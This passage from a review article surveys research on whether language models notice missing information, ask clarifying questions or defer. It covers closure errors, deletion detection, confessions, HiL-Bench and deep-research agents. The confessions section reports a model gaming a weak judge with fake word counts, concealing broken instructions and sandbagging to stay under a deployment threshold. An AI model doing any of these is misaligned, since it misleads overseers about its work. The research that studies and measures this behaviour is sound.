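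Their rule justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete for its scope, S(*E*), and that scope contains the scope of the question, S(*q*) (that is, S(*q*) ⊆ S(*E*)). In half of the pairs, the evidence is partial, which breaks the first condition, and in the rest it is complete but for the wrong scope, such as a different period, which breaks the second.

A model can make two kinds of error. Over-closure means answering "no" when the evidence leaves the matter open, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when the evidence justifies a "no". The table gives both rates, over-closure first, for three small models under seven prompts.

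| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule for a justified "no" | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" when in doubt | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
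| Certificate | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |
| Certificate, with step-by-step reasoning | 25% / 4% | 18% / 7% | 40% / 2% |

Several of the prompts mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Asking Qwen to take a second look cut its over-closure from 27% to 9% but raised its under-closure from 13% to 42%. The same request had the opposite effect on Gemma. Step-by-step reasoning was more useful. Combined with the rule, it raised the share of pairs in which a model got both versions right from 23–48% with no rule to 68–80%.

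That improvement largely did not extend to cases where the model had to judge coverage from the type of source. With the rule and reasoning, all three models got at least 94% of the complete-and-partial pairs right when the text stated or paraphrased its coverage, but only 6% to 15% when the only clue was a phrase such as "highlights digest" or "activity feed". Almost all of the errors in these cases were on partial sources. Across the four prompts that Min and colleagues examine most closely, models recognised 82.4% to 100% of the implicitly complete sources but only 0% to 27.9% of the implicitly partial ones.

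Another prompt, which had Qwen take a second look, raised its recognition of implicitly partial sources to 57.7% but lowered its recognition of complete ones to 53.8%. This means Qwen answered "unknown" for 58% of the partial sources and about 46% of the complete ones, so its answers barely distinguished between them.

Real documents gave similar results. Min and colleagues asked models whether a phrase appeared in any title in two collections of conference papers. They gave the models either the full index of one collection or an incomplete selection from both, neither of which is enough to justify a "no". With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, all three models correctly answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time when they had the full index of one collection. With the incomplete selection, Qwen did so 66.5% of the time, Claude Haiku 27.8% and Gemma 3.4%.

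None of these is a frontier model, so the rates may be weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The format also restricts what a model can express, because CROWN-QA has no label for some good answers. For example, a person might reply that none of the listed titles matches but that the list is only a digest. Still, a program that accepts only "yes", "no" or "unknown" imposes the same restriction, and its records would not distinguish a wrong "no" from a correct one.

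The certificate in the table is a structured reply with three fields. The model states the scope of the question, what the evidence covers and how completely, and whether the evidence is complete for the question ("true" or "false"). Software turns "true" into "no" and "false" into "unknown". For the manager's question, the fields could read "all suppliers", "folders 1 to 3 of 5" and "false". The certificate is close to a gap report, since comparing the first two fields shows what is missing.

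Asking for a certificate improved results for Qwen and Claude Haiku compared with stating the rule alone, but it worsened Gemma's over-closure. Certificates also help diagnose errors. Min and colleagues found that the first wrong field in an incorrect certificate was most often the description of the evidence (50% of cases for Qwen, 45% for Haiku and 72% for Gemma). So the models more often misdescribed what the evidence covered than misread the question. But the fields record what a model writes, and Min and colleagues don't treat them as a view of its internal reasoning.

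### Finding what someone removed

A system can also find a gap by comparing what it has with what should be there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison about as easy as possible by giving models a document and a copy with roughly a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, then asking for the missing items. Its 4,302 tasks use poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

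The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on code, where no model exceeded 40%. Reasoning raised scores somewhat, but the models often wrote several times more text than the document contained, perhaps because they were reconstructing it line by line.

Models were much better at spotting additions than deletions. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from the Harry Potter books into poems and code and asked three models to find them. The models' F1 scores were about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. On deletions, the same models scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code.

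Fu and colleagues suspect that models have trouble noticing deletions because of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text. Attention can focus on an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to focus on. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. These results fit their explanation but don't establish it, because the marker also reveals how many items are missing and where, which would help a system of any design.

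The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think long deletions are easier to detect because a model can recite the original until the text resumes. The metric may also contribute, because the same number of false alarms lowers precision, and so F1, by more when there are fewer real deletions to find.

These scores may not reflect current models. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the same ones still lead the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. A simple program can solve every task by comparing the two versions, so an agent that can run code doesn't need to rely on its own reading. This method doesn't work when the missing content is a fact that could be worded in many ways.

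Some doctors use AI "scribes" that draft a clinical note from the transcript of a consultation, and a second model then checks the draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight designs of checker on 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was sound, and the other had a single fact missing, added or altered. The checkers gave the flawed note a lower score than the sound one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would achieve 50%.

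Having the checker list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better than having it look for anything missing. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several checks didn't solve the problem. When the listing and checking were done in separate steps, the checker caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. When a single prompt covered the whole procedure, it caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions. They also failed when the note repeated the deleted fact somewhere else, although that kind of omission probably matters less to a reader.

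Fox and colleagues point to an earlier study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to AI checkers. Their remedy would suit the purchasing manager, who could ask the system to account for folders 1 to 5 in turn, because asking only whether it missed anything gives it nothing to check.

A list of broad topics is less useful than a list of facts for finding what a report is missing. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 AI-written reports on five disasters with 121 reports by humanitarian organisations. The models worked from Twitter posts, and some of their prompts listed 15 topics that professional reports usually cover. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best AI setup scored 0.827 for topic coverage and the professionals scored 0.821, a difference that chance could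 easily explain. But across the three main disasters, the AI reports contained only 5.4% to 11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day.

Most of those figures never appeared in the posts, so a better model could not have recovered them from the same material. A report's headings could make it look finished even when it lacked most of the official numbers. Kumar therefore advises reviewers to check the figures, dates and sources in such a draft.

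### Reporting too many gaps

The opposite error is common when the request is open-ended. *BRQGen* (Sungur, Köşüş and colleagues, 2026) had models review bug reports, which often lack details that developers need to reproduce a software fault. In one example from Home Assistant, a home-automation project, a developer took four weeks to ask which components were involved, and the project closed the report four days later.

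Sungur and colleagues collected 429 reports on which developers had asked the user for more information, and 429 that developers had resolved without further comment from the user. They told three models to list missing or unclear information and rate the severity of each gap as low, medium or high. Software then labelled a report incomplete if the list contained anything. The researchers later tried a stricter rule that counted only high-severity gaps. The table leaves out two incomplete reports that caused a technical error.

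| Model | Incomplete reports flagged, any gap | Complete reports flagged, any gap | Incomplete reports flagged, severe gaps only | Complete reports flagged, severe gaps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 99.1% | 83.2% | 89.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 98.1% | 90.9% | 80.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 99.8% | 87.1% | 52.0% |

Under the original rule, the models called almost every report incomplete. Gemini's flags had a precision of 54%, compared with 50% for flagging every report. DeepSeek accepted one complete report out of 429. The design was partly responsible, since a single trivial gap was enough for a flag and nearly any bug report could include one more detail. The severity ratings were more informative. Counting only severe gaps raised the precision of Qwen's flags from 52% to 71% but lowered their recall from 98% to 81%.

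The test also put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. Sungur and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning to make the results more repeatable. They didn't manually check the reports they counted as complete, and developers may have fixed some of those bugs despite poor descriptions. They also chose the stricter rule after seeing the results, so that rule needs testing on new reports.

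Half of the reports in this test were incomplete. If the share is much lower in ordinary use, false alarms could far outnumber correct flags. Home Assistant's developers labeled 2,742 of 71,527 closed reports (3.8%) "needs more information". If only those were incomplete, Qwen's stricter rule would flag about 31 incomplete reports and 318 complete ones in every 1,000. The true share is surely higher, because developers don't label every incomplete report, but it would have to be far higher for false alarms to fall to a tolerable level.

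Sungur and colleagues also checked whether the models named the right gaps. For each gap, the model wrote a question to the user, and the researchers compared these questions with the 1,073 that developers had actually asked. Another model matched the questions, and its matches agreed fairly well with human judgements on a sample. The three models covered between 35.4% and 51.8% of the developers' questions. They did better on information that the project's standard form already requests than on details specific to the fault. DeepSeek covered the most, mainly because it asked the most questions, about 4.4 per report in the first round against fewer than three for the other two.

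A model can correctly call a report incomplete and still ask for the wrong things. Tests should therefore score whether the model flags a gap separately from what it says is missing, as Tallam's benchmark does, and any score for the latter should account for how many gaps the model lists.

### Confessions about unmet instructions

These tests all examine how models describe their evidence or someone else's text. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report shortcomings in its own work. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to produce a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and records any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

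In training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats on a task and admits it, it keeps any reward from the cheating and gets a second reward for the admission. The reward model assesses whether the list of instructions is complete, whether the analysis is accurate, and whether the confession covers the uncertainties. It doesn't need to determine whether the answer really broke an instruction.

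A model that can fool the judge of its answer might also fool the judge of its confession. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) still expect honest confessions to earn more reward than dishonest ones. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. Suppose also that denying the trick would fool the judge of the confession half of the time. The model can instead admit the trick by pointing to the line of code that contains it, which is easy to write and verify. If that convinces the judge more than half of the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it.

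OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, and the judge often accepted this. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the confessions became more accurate as training continued, until the model reported nearly all of its failures. In OpenAI's published example, the confession marks the word-count instruction as not met.

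OpenAI ran a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, including cheating, broken instructions and hallucination. The main result was that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, not of failures. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of its answers, it would have concealed or overlooked 22% of its failures. If it had misbehaved in 80%, the share would be 5.5%. The figure therefore can't show how far to trust a confession that reports no problems.

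Barak and colleagues later used a newer version of the method to compare confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the model seldom confessed to things it hadn't done even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an instruction. Before training, it had often said it was unsure. After training, results were worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures, it admitted to giving wrong answers but not to trying to stay under the limit.

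Confessions could help most with unfinished work. An agent that read three of the five folders it could access has a record of what it opened, and its list of instructions would include "review all five folders." Assessing that instruction separately might prevent the kind of overclaiming that Smyth and colleagues found in file reviews. But OpenAI doesn't describe testing confessions on unfinished work or on evidence that a system can't reach, so the 4.4% figure shouldn't be read as a rate of undisclosed gaps.

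The method is more clearly limited when the model hasn't noticed a gap. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about deliberate deception but less so about incompleteness, where the typical problem is an unnoticed omission. If the manager's system had overlooked Birch's late deliveries in folder 2, it would still honestly report that it had reviewed the folder.

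A confession also comes after the answer and doesn't correct it. The manager would still receive the list with only Alder and Birch on it, and would learn about the unread folders only if the software requested a confession and passed it on.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions with having a second model read the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In many of their tests, the second model did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though adding the confession sometimes helped. Many of those tests concerned whether a hint or a bias influenced the answer, which a confession isn't designed to reveal. Barak and colleagues also expect the fixed format to miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A model might mention in its reasoning that a folder looked unusually thin, but a confession has no obvious place for that remark unless the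 model treats it as an uncertainty.

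## Tests of whether agents ask or escalate

The purchasing manager gets a gap report or a confession after the system has done the work. An agent that asks a question while it is still working can use the reply. But every question interrupts someone, so a fair test has to count unnecessary questions as well as necessary ones the agent failed to ask.

### Gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether agents ask or escalate, from Scale AI, a company that evaluates models and supplies training data. The test has 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. The researchers started with tasks that leading models could already solve. Annotators then removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each one, creating 1,131 "blockers" in all.

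| Kind of blocker | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick" |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | A query covers "countries in the Middle East", a list on which users differ |
| Contradictory information | 22% | A request about northern California schools names southern ones |

The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses another model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of a person. The model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the missing detail if the question targets one of them. Otherwise the tool returns "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve only one blocker, and very broad questions count as irrelevant.

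Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without the tool and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time with every missing detail restored. Guessing therefore rarely works, and most failures should come from not asking.

Most blockers become apparent only during the work. An agent may not realise that "quick" has no definition until it has searched the database and the business notes. When Trinh and colleagues removed Claude Opus 4.6's tools for inspecting the database, leaving it with the task description and ask_human, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent therefore can't do well on this test by asking all its questions before it starts.

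### Scoring the questions

The test's main score, Ask-F1, applies the F1 formula to questions. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4 ÷ 50, or 8%, so

Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%.

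An agent that found the same four with ten questions would score 53%, and one that needed only five questions would score 80%. An agent that asked a single good question and guessed the rest would score 33%, more than double the score of the agent with 50 questions. Whether that ranking is right depends on how disruptive a question is and how much harm a wrong guess does, and Ask-F1 includes neither.

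The table compares the agents' pass rates when they had every detail from the start and when they had to ask. A pass means at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Pass, full information | Pass, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database queries* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
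| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| *Software changes* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model lost more than 50 percentage points, but the all-or-nothing design magnifies the loss. An agent passes a task only if it resolves every blocker. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, it would ask about all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39.3% on database queries. In ordinary work, an agent that resolved three of four blockers might still produce something useful.

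### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues had another model classify more than 3,600 failures. The two GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without asking. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task. Each of those tasks had about four blockers, so its recall could not have passed 25%. In one run, GPT-5.4 matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to a database column that did not exist, according to the notes it had been given.

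Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem but failed to resolve it. On database tasks without ask_human, the classifier attributed 20 of Claude's failures to pursuing the wrong goal or making something up. In nine of those, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. With the tool available, it did the same in eight of 20. These numbers are small, but other tests have also found a gap between detecting a problem and acting on it.

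Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, 6.6 on average, but many were poorly targeted. Still, being able to ask seemed to make it more likely to attempt the crucial tool call. It never made that call in 28 of its 50 tool-use failures when it couldn't ask questions, compared with only three of 17 when it could. The rest of those 17 were calls with wrong details. Gemini showed no such benefit on software tasks.

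There is little evidence for Trinh and colleagues' view that these patterns are stable traits of each model family, since Claude and Gemini are represented by one model each. In their longer list of results, GPT-5.5 asked about 53% of blockers across both kinds of task, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4, so reluctance to ask isn't a fixed trait of GPT models.

### Training a model to ask

A training experiment suggests that models can learn this skill. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that identified a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also earned up to 1 point, equal to the share of blockers it had found.

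Precision, recall and the pass rate all rose on the held-out tasks, even though training didn't reward completing tasks. Training on database queries also improved asking on software tasks, and vice versa, though by a smaller amount. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because both kinds of task use the same tool, the same three types of blocker and the same number of blockers. The model may partly have learned that tasks in this format always have a few details missing. Adding some tasks with no missing details to the test would help separate these explanations.

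The reward also encourages questions. In a task with four blockers, finding each one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a blocker is above 0.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%. A person who had to answer the questions might set a higher threshold.

### Current scores and real people

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. These appear to be pass rates over both kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3 on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so the new scores are best compared with others on the leaderboard. Even so, the leading score has roughly doubled since Opus 4.6.

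If newer models are no better than the reference models at guessing the missing details, passing this many tasks means resolving every blocker in most of them. The pass rate doesn't measure how many needless questions the agents asked.

It also depends on an unusually helpful simulated human. The ask_human tool immediately returns the exact detail needed, with no misunderstandings, memory lapses or changes of mind. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) compared simulated and real replies on planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, using 79 sessions with 19 people. After an agent proposed an incorrect plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. An agent may therefore have to rephrase a question and ask a real person again when a simulated user would have given the answer the first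 time.

Zhou also added facts that sounded relevant but didn't affect the best plan. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. The models were asking about the general area of the problem and did little to single out questions whose answers would change the plan. HiL-Bench can't measure this selectivity well because each of its blockers is essential by design.

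### Research agents that fill the gap themselves

Users of a deep research agent, which searches many sources and writes a long report, often don't know enough to ask a precise question. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected queries that three junior researchers had revised after an unsatisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query included information missing from the first, usually the scope of the question, a technical term or a preference about the answer.

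Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing benchmarks. They sorted the agents' responses into three groups:

- *Unaware*: the agent answers as if the query were complete.
- *Assume*: it recognises the ambiguity, states an assumption and carries on.
- *Ask*: it stops and requests clarification.

The table gives results for the largest benchmark, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of detail removed where present. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well a report covers a checklist written for the original query.

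| Agent | Unaware | Assume | Ask | Score, complete query | Score, stripped query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 87.2% | 12.6% | 0.2% | 0.791 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 74.3% | 7.6% | 18.1% | 0.610 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 92.8% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.840 | 0.334 |

The agents stated assumptions more often on another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu did so in 51% of runs. Asking remained rare everywhere. When queries were fully stripped, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents asked in at most 2%.

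Checking the citations would not have revealed the problem, because citations can support a report on the wrong subject. For the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the share of cited documents that supported the text hardly changed. One query originally concerned a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

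"Unaware" is not always a mistake, though. The stripped version of that query is a reasonable question about bleeding in general, and an agent couldn't tell from it that the user had surgery in mind. In another example, replacing "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" raised the score. Wen and colleagues didn't report how often the agents asked about complete queries, so we can't tell from the study whether GPT-5.4 asks at the right times or just asks more.

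Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than "unaware" ones in three of four conditions. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice the more serious gaps, which would lower quality more whether or not the agent stated an assumption. The result therefore doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. A stated assumption also lets the reader spot the misunderstanding on the first page, a benefit the checklist doesn't measure.

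### Knowing when to stop asking

An agent that does ask may still stop asking too soon. Huang and colleagues tested this with 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They scored the final answer separately from "final sufficiency", which is whether the information a model gathered leaves only one possible answer. In one example, a model has to identify a swimming animal. It might learn that the animal has no gills and correctly guess "dolphin". The answer would count as accurate, but the information would be insufficient because a penguin or a turtle would also fit.

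On the MediQ medical questions, a model with 30 billion parameters got roughly 60% to 70% of cases right from the initial, incomplete information, so scoring it on accuracy alone would have given it credit for questions it didn't need to ask.

On logic problems, models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one in only about 0.6% of cases. This was fairly easy to avoid because the models were asked how many facts were missing. They were much worse at choosing the right facts. When two were missing, no model picked the correct set more than 40% of the time, and when three were missing, none exceeded 20%. Telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little.

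Asking again made up for some poor first questions. Huang and colleagues compared runs in which the first question was useful with runs in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the two groups gathered sufficient information at rates within 5 percentage points of each other. The number of turns also correlated more strongly with success when more facts were missing, rising from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 at the highest level tested. These are correlations across a small set of models, so they don't prove that longer questioning caused the success.

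The order of questions also matters when one answer determines what to ask next. In problems built from clinical guidelines, the right examination depends on whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic, so a model has to establish that first. Models that asked in the wrong order made more diagnostic errors, even when they eventually collected every necessary fact.

In these problems, all questions are equally burdensome and the simulated sources are always available, so an agent has little reason to stop asking early. It would have more reason to stop if it were questioning a busy manager.

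### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose a system has probability *p* of being right on its own and *q* with help, an error costs *L*, and asking costs *γ*. Asking is worthwhile if

(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *γ*.

The left side is the expected saving from fewer errors. Here are four cases for the purchasing manager's system, with losses in minutes of her time.

| Decision | *p* | *q* | *L* | *γ* | Expected saving | Ask? |
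|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one day late count as a breach? | 70% | 95% | 60 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| The same question during a meeting | 70% | 95% | 60 | 20 | 15 | No |
| Which delivery record to read next | 70% | 95% | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | No |
| A technical point she barely knows | 70% | 72% | 60 | 5 | 1.2 | No |

The system is 70% sure in every row, so its confidence alone doesn't determine whether it should ask. The rule is equivalent to asking when *p* is below *q* − *γ*/*L*, which is 87% in the first row. This is Chow's answer-or-abstain rule with the value of asking in place of the fixed credit for abstaining.

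*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites Eric Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should decide in roughly this way when to act and when to involve its user. Machine-learning researchers developed a related idea called learning to defer, which *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) credits to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), Mozannar and Sontag (2020) and later work. The model learns two tasks together, making predictions and choosing which cases to pass to an expert, so the expert's strengths influence the choice.

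A simple confidence threshold does not account for those strengths. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of being right on one case, where the expert has 50%, and an 80% chance on another, where the expert has 99%. A threshold of 70% would hand over the first case and keep the second. Keeping the first and handing over the second would give a better chance of a right answer in both cases. Learning which cases to hand over requires records of how well the expert does on different kinds of case, which a company may not have for its purchasing manager.

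### Handing over to a stronger model

The expert can be another model. Companies often use a small, cheap model for most requests and send the hard ones to a larger model, but they usually decide whether to do so before the small model starts or after it has finished. Shaikh proposes letting the small model hand over partway through an answer.

As it writes, software tracks signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A formula learned from past answers turns these signals into a running estimate, *B*, of the chance that the finished answer will be right. If each further token costs *κ* and *n* tokens remain, the simplest rule is to hand over when

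*B* < *q* − *γ*/*L* + *nκ*/*L*.

The last term is new. Abandoning a doomed answer early saves the cost of finishing it, so the threshold is higher at the start.

Shaikh tested the rule in a simulation of 40,000 queries with invented signals. The small model was right 60% of the time and the large one 90%. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover to the large model and 0.002 for each of 40 tokens. The rule's threshold fell from 0.83 at the first token to 0.75 at the last. Because the estimated chance that the small model was right started at 0.60, the rule handed over 62% of queries after a single token, when it had little information about them.

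A better policy accounts for the low cost of generating one more token, which may resolve the uncertainty. It kept the threshold below 0.1 until the final token, handed over 40% of queries and got 96.0% right, compared with 93.4% for the simple rule, at lower cost. Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from the 96% exceeding the large model's own accuracy, because the simulation assumed that the large model does equally well on easy and hard queries, which real models don't.

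In the same simulation, Shaikh gave some failing answers the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of failures looked confident, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and handovers fell from 47% of queries to 37%, although more were needed. Changing the threshold cannot correct these errors, because their signals are identical to those of successes.

The only test with real models was small, with 257 programming tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B solved 62.3% of them and the 7B version 80.9%. When the small model could hand over a task partway through, the pair solved 74.7% while generating about as many tokens in total as the small model alone. Waiting for the small model to finish before deciding whether to hand over took about 40% more tokens for the same accuracy. Token counts understate the compute used by both methods, since each token from the larger model takes more compute. The test also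 used a single fixed threshold, so the more sophisticated policy was tested only in the simulation.

A stronger model doesn't always complete the answer. The 7B version failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model got wrong, and no model could open folder 4 or decide what the manager meant by "breach".

### Several agents and one person

Now suppose the manager has several agents working at once, all with questions for her. An agent can also look for the answer itself, for instance in records of earlier orders. Wang and colleagues model this choice mathematically. An agent that has already asked and has no other work should keep searching while it waits if

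chance that the next search succeeds × (cost of her answer + expected cost of waiting) > cost of a search.

In their example, each period of waiting costs 1, the manager's answer costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The manager is free half the time, so the expected wait is two periods and the expected total cost of asking is 3. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success and an expected benefit of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, well above its cost. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. After five failures, the next search has about a 2% chance of success and an expected benefit of 0.07, which is less than its cost, so the agent should wait for the manager.

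An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner. An idle agent loses little by searching first, but a busy one can ask and keep working while it waits for the answer. In one example, the chance that the manager had to answer rose from 50% to 75% when the agent was given one unit of other work, though it acted optimally in both cases. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's time.

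The best order for answering questions also depends on the whole queue. In an example from Wang and colleagues, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving her free for the third task.

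The method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing one manager, and adds that delay to the cost of asking. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It cost 18% less than always asking and 29% less than searching once before asking. Compared with letting each agent decide as if it had the manager to itself, the benefit averaged only 1.1%, but it reached 12% in simulations with 48 tasks.

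Wang and colleagues also ran the method with real language models doing procurement tasks, in which an agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that met an unstated delivery deadline. A script played the person. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method saved 11% compared with agents deciding separately, but the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the method saved nothing.

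In that trial, a central program decided when to ask, rather than the language models. It used the true probabilities that a search would succeed and that the person would be free. It also had information from the start about which fact each agent was missing, and HiL-Bench suggests that agents often fail to identify what they are missing.

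## Tests inside the model: does it register that something is missing?

A model that never asks about a gap may have missed it, or may have detected it and answered anyway. In the second case, the model already has a signal of the gap and only needs to act on it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers compare the model's answers with its replies to direct questions about the gap. They also read and alter the numbers the model computes before it answers.

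### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, argue that models often recognise an ambiguous question but answer it as if it were clear. They tested ten models on 1,000 user questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because different actresses played the role in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

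The models answered the questions and, in a separate task, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5-nano, checked the answers for refusals and clarifying questions. The models usually answered more than 95% of questions, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5%. Yet in the judging task, most labeled 55% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous.

The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so this result doesn't necessarily show that they recognized ambiguity without acting on it. Balanced accuracy accounts for both kinds of error by averaging the share of ambiguous questions and the share of clear questions that a model judged correctly. A model that gave every question the same label would score 50%. The table covers six of the models, working without retrieved documents.

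| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 62% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 59% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 55% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 54% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
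| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 51% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

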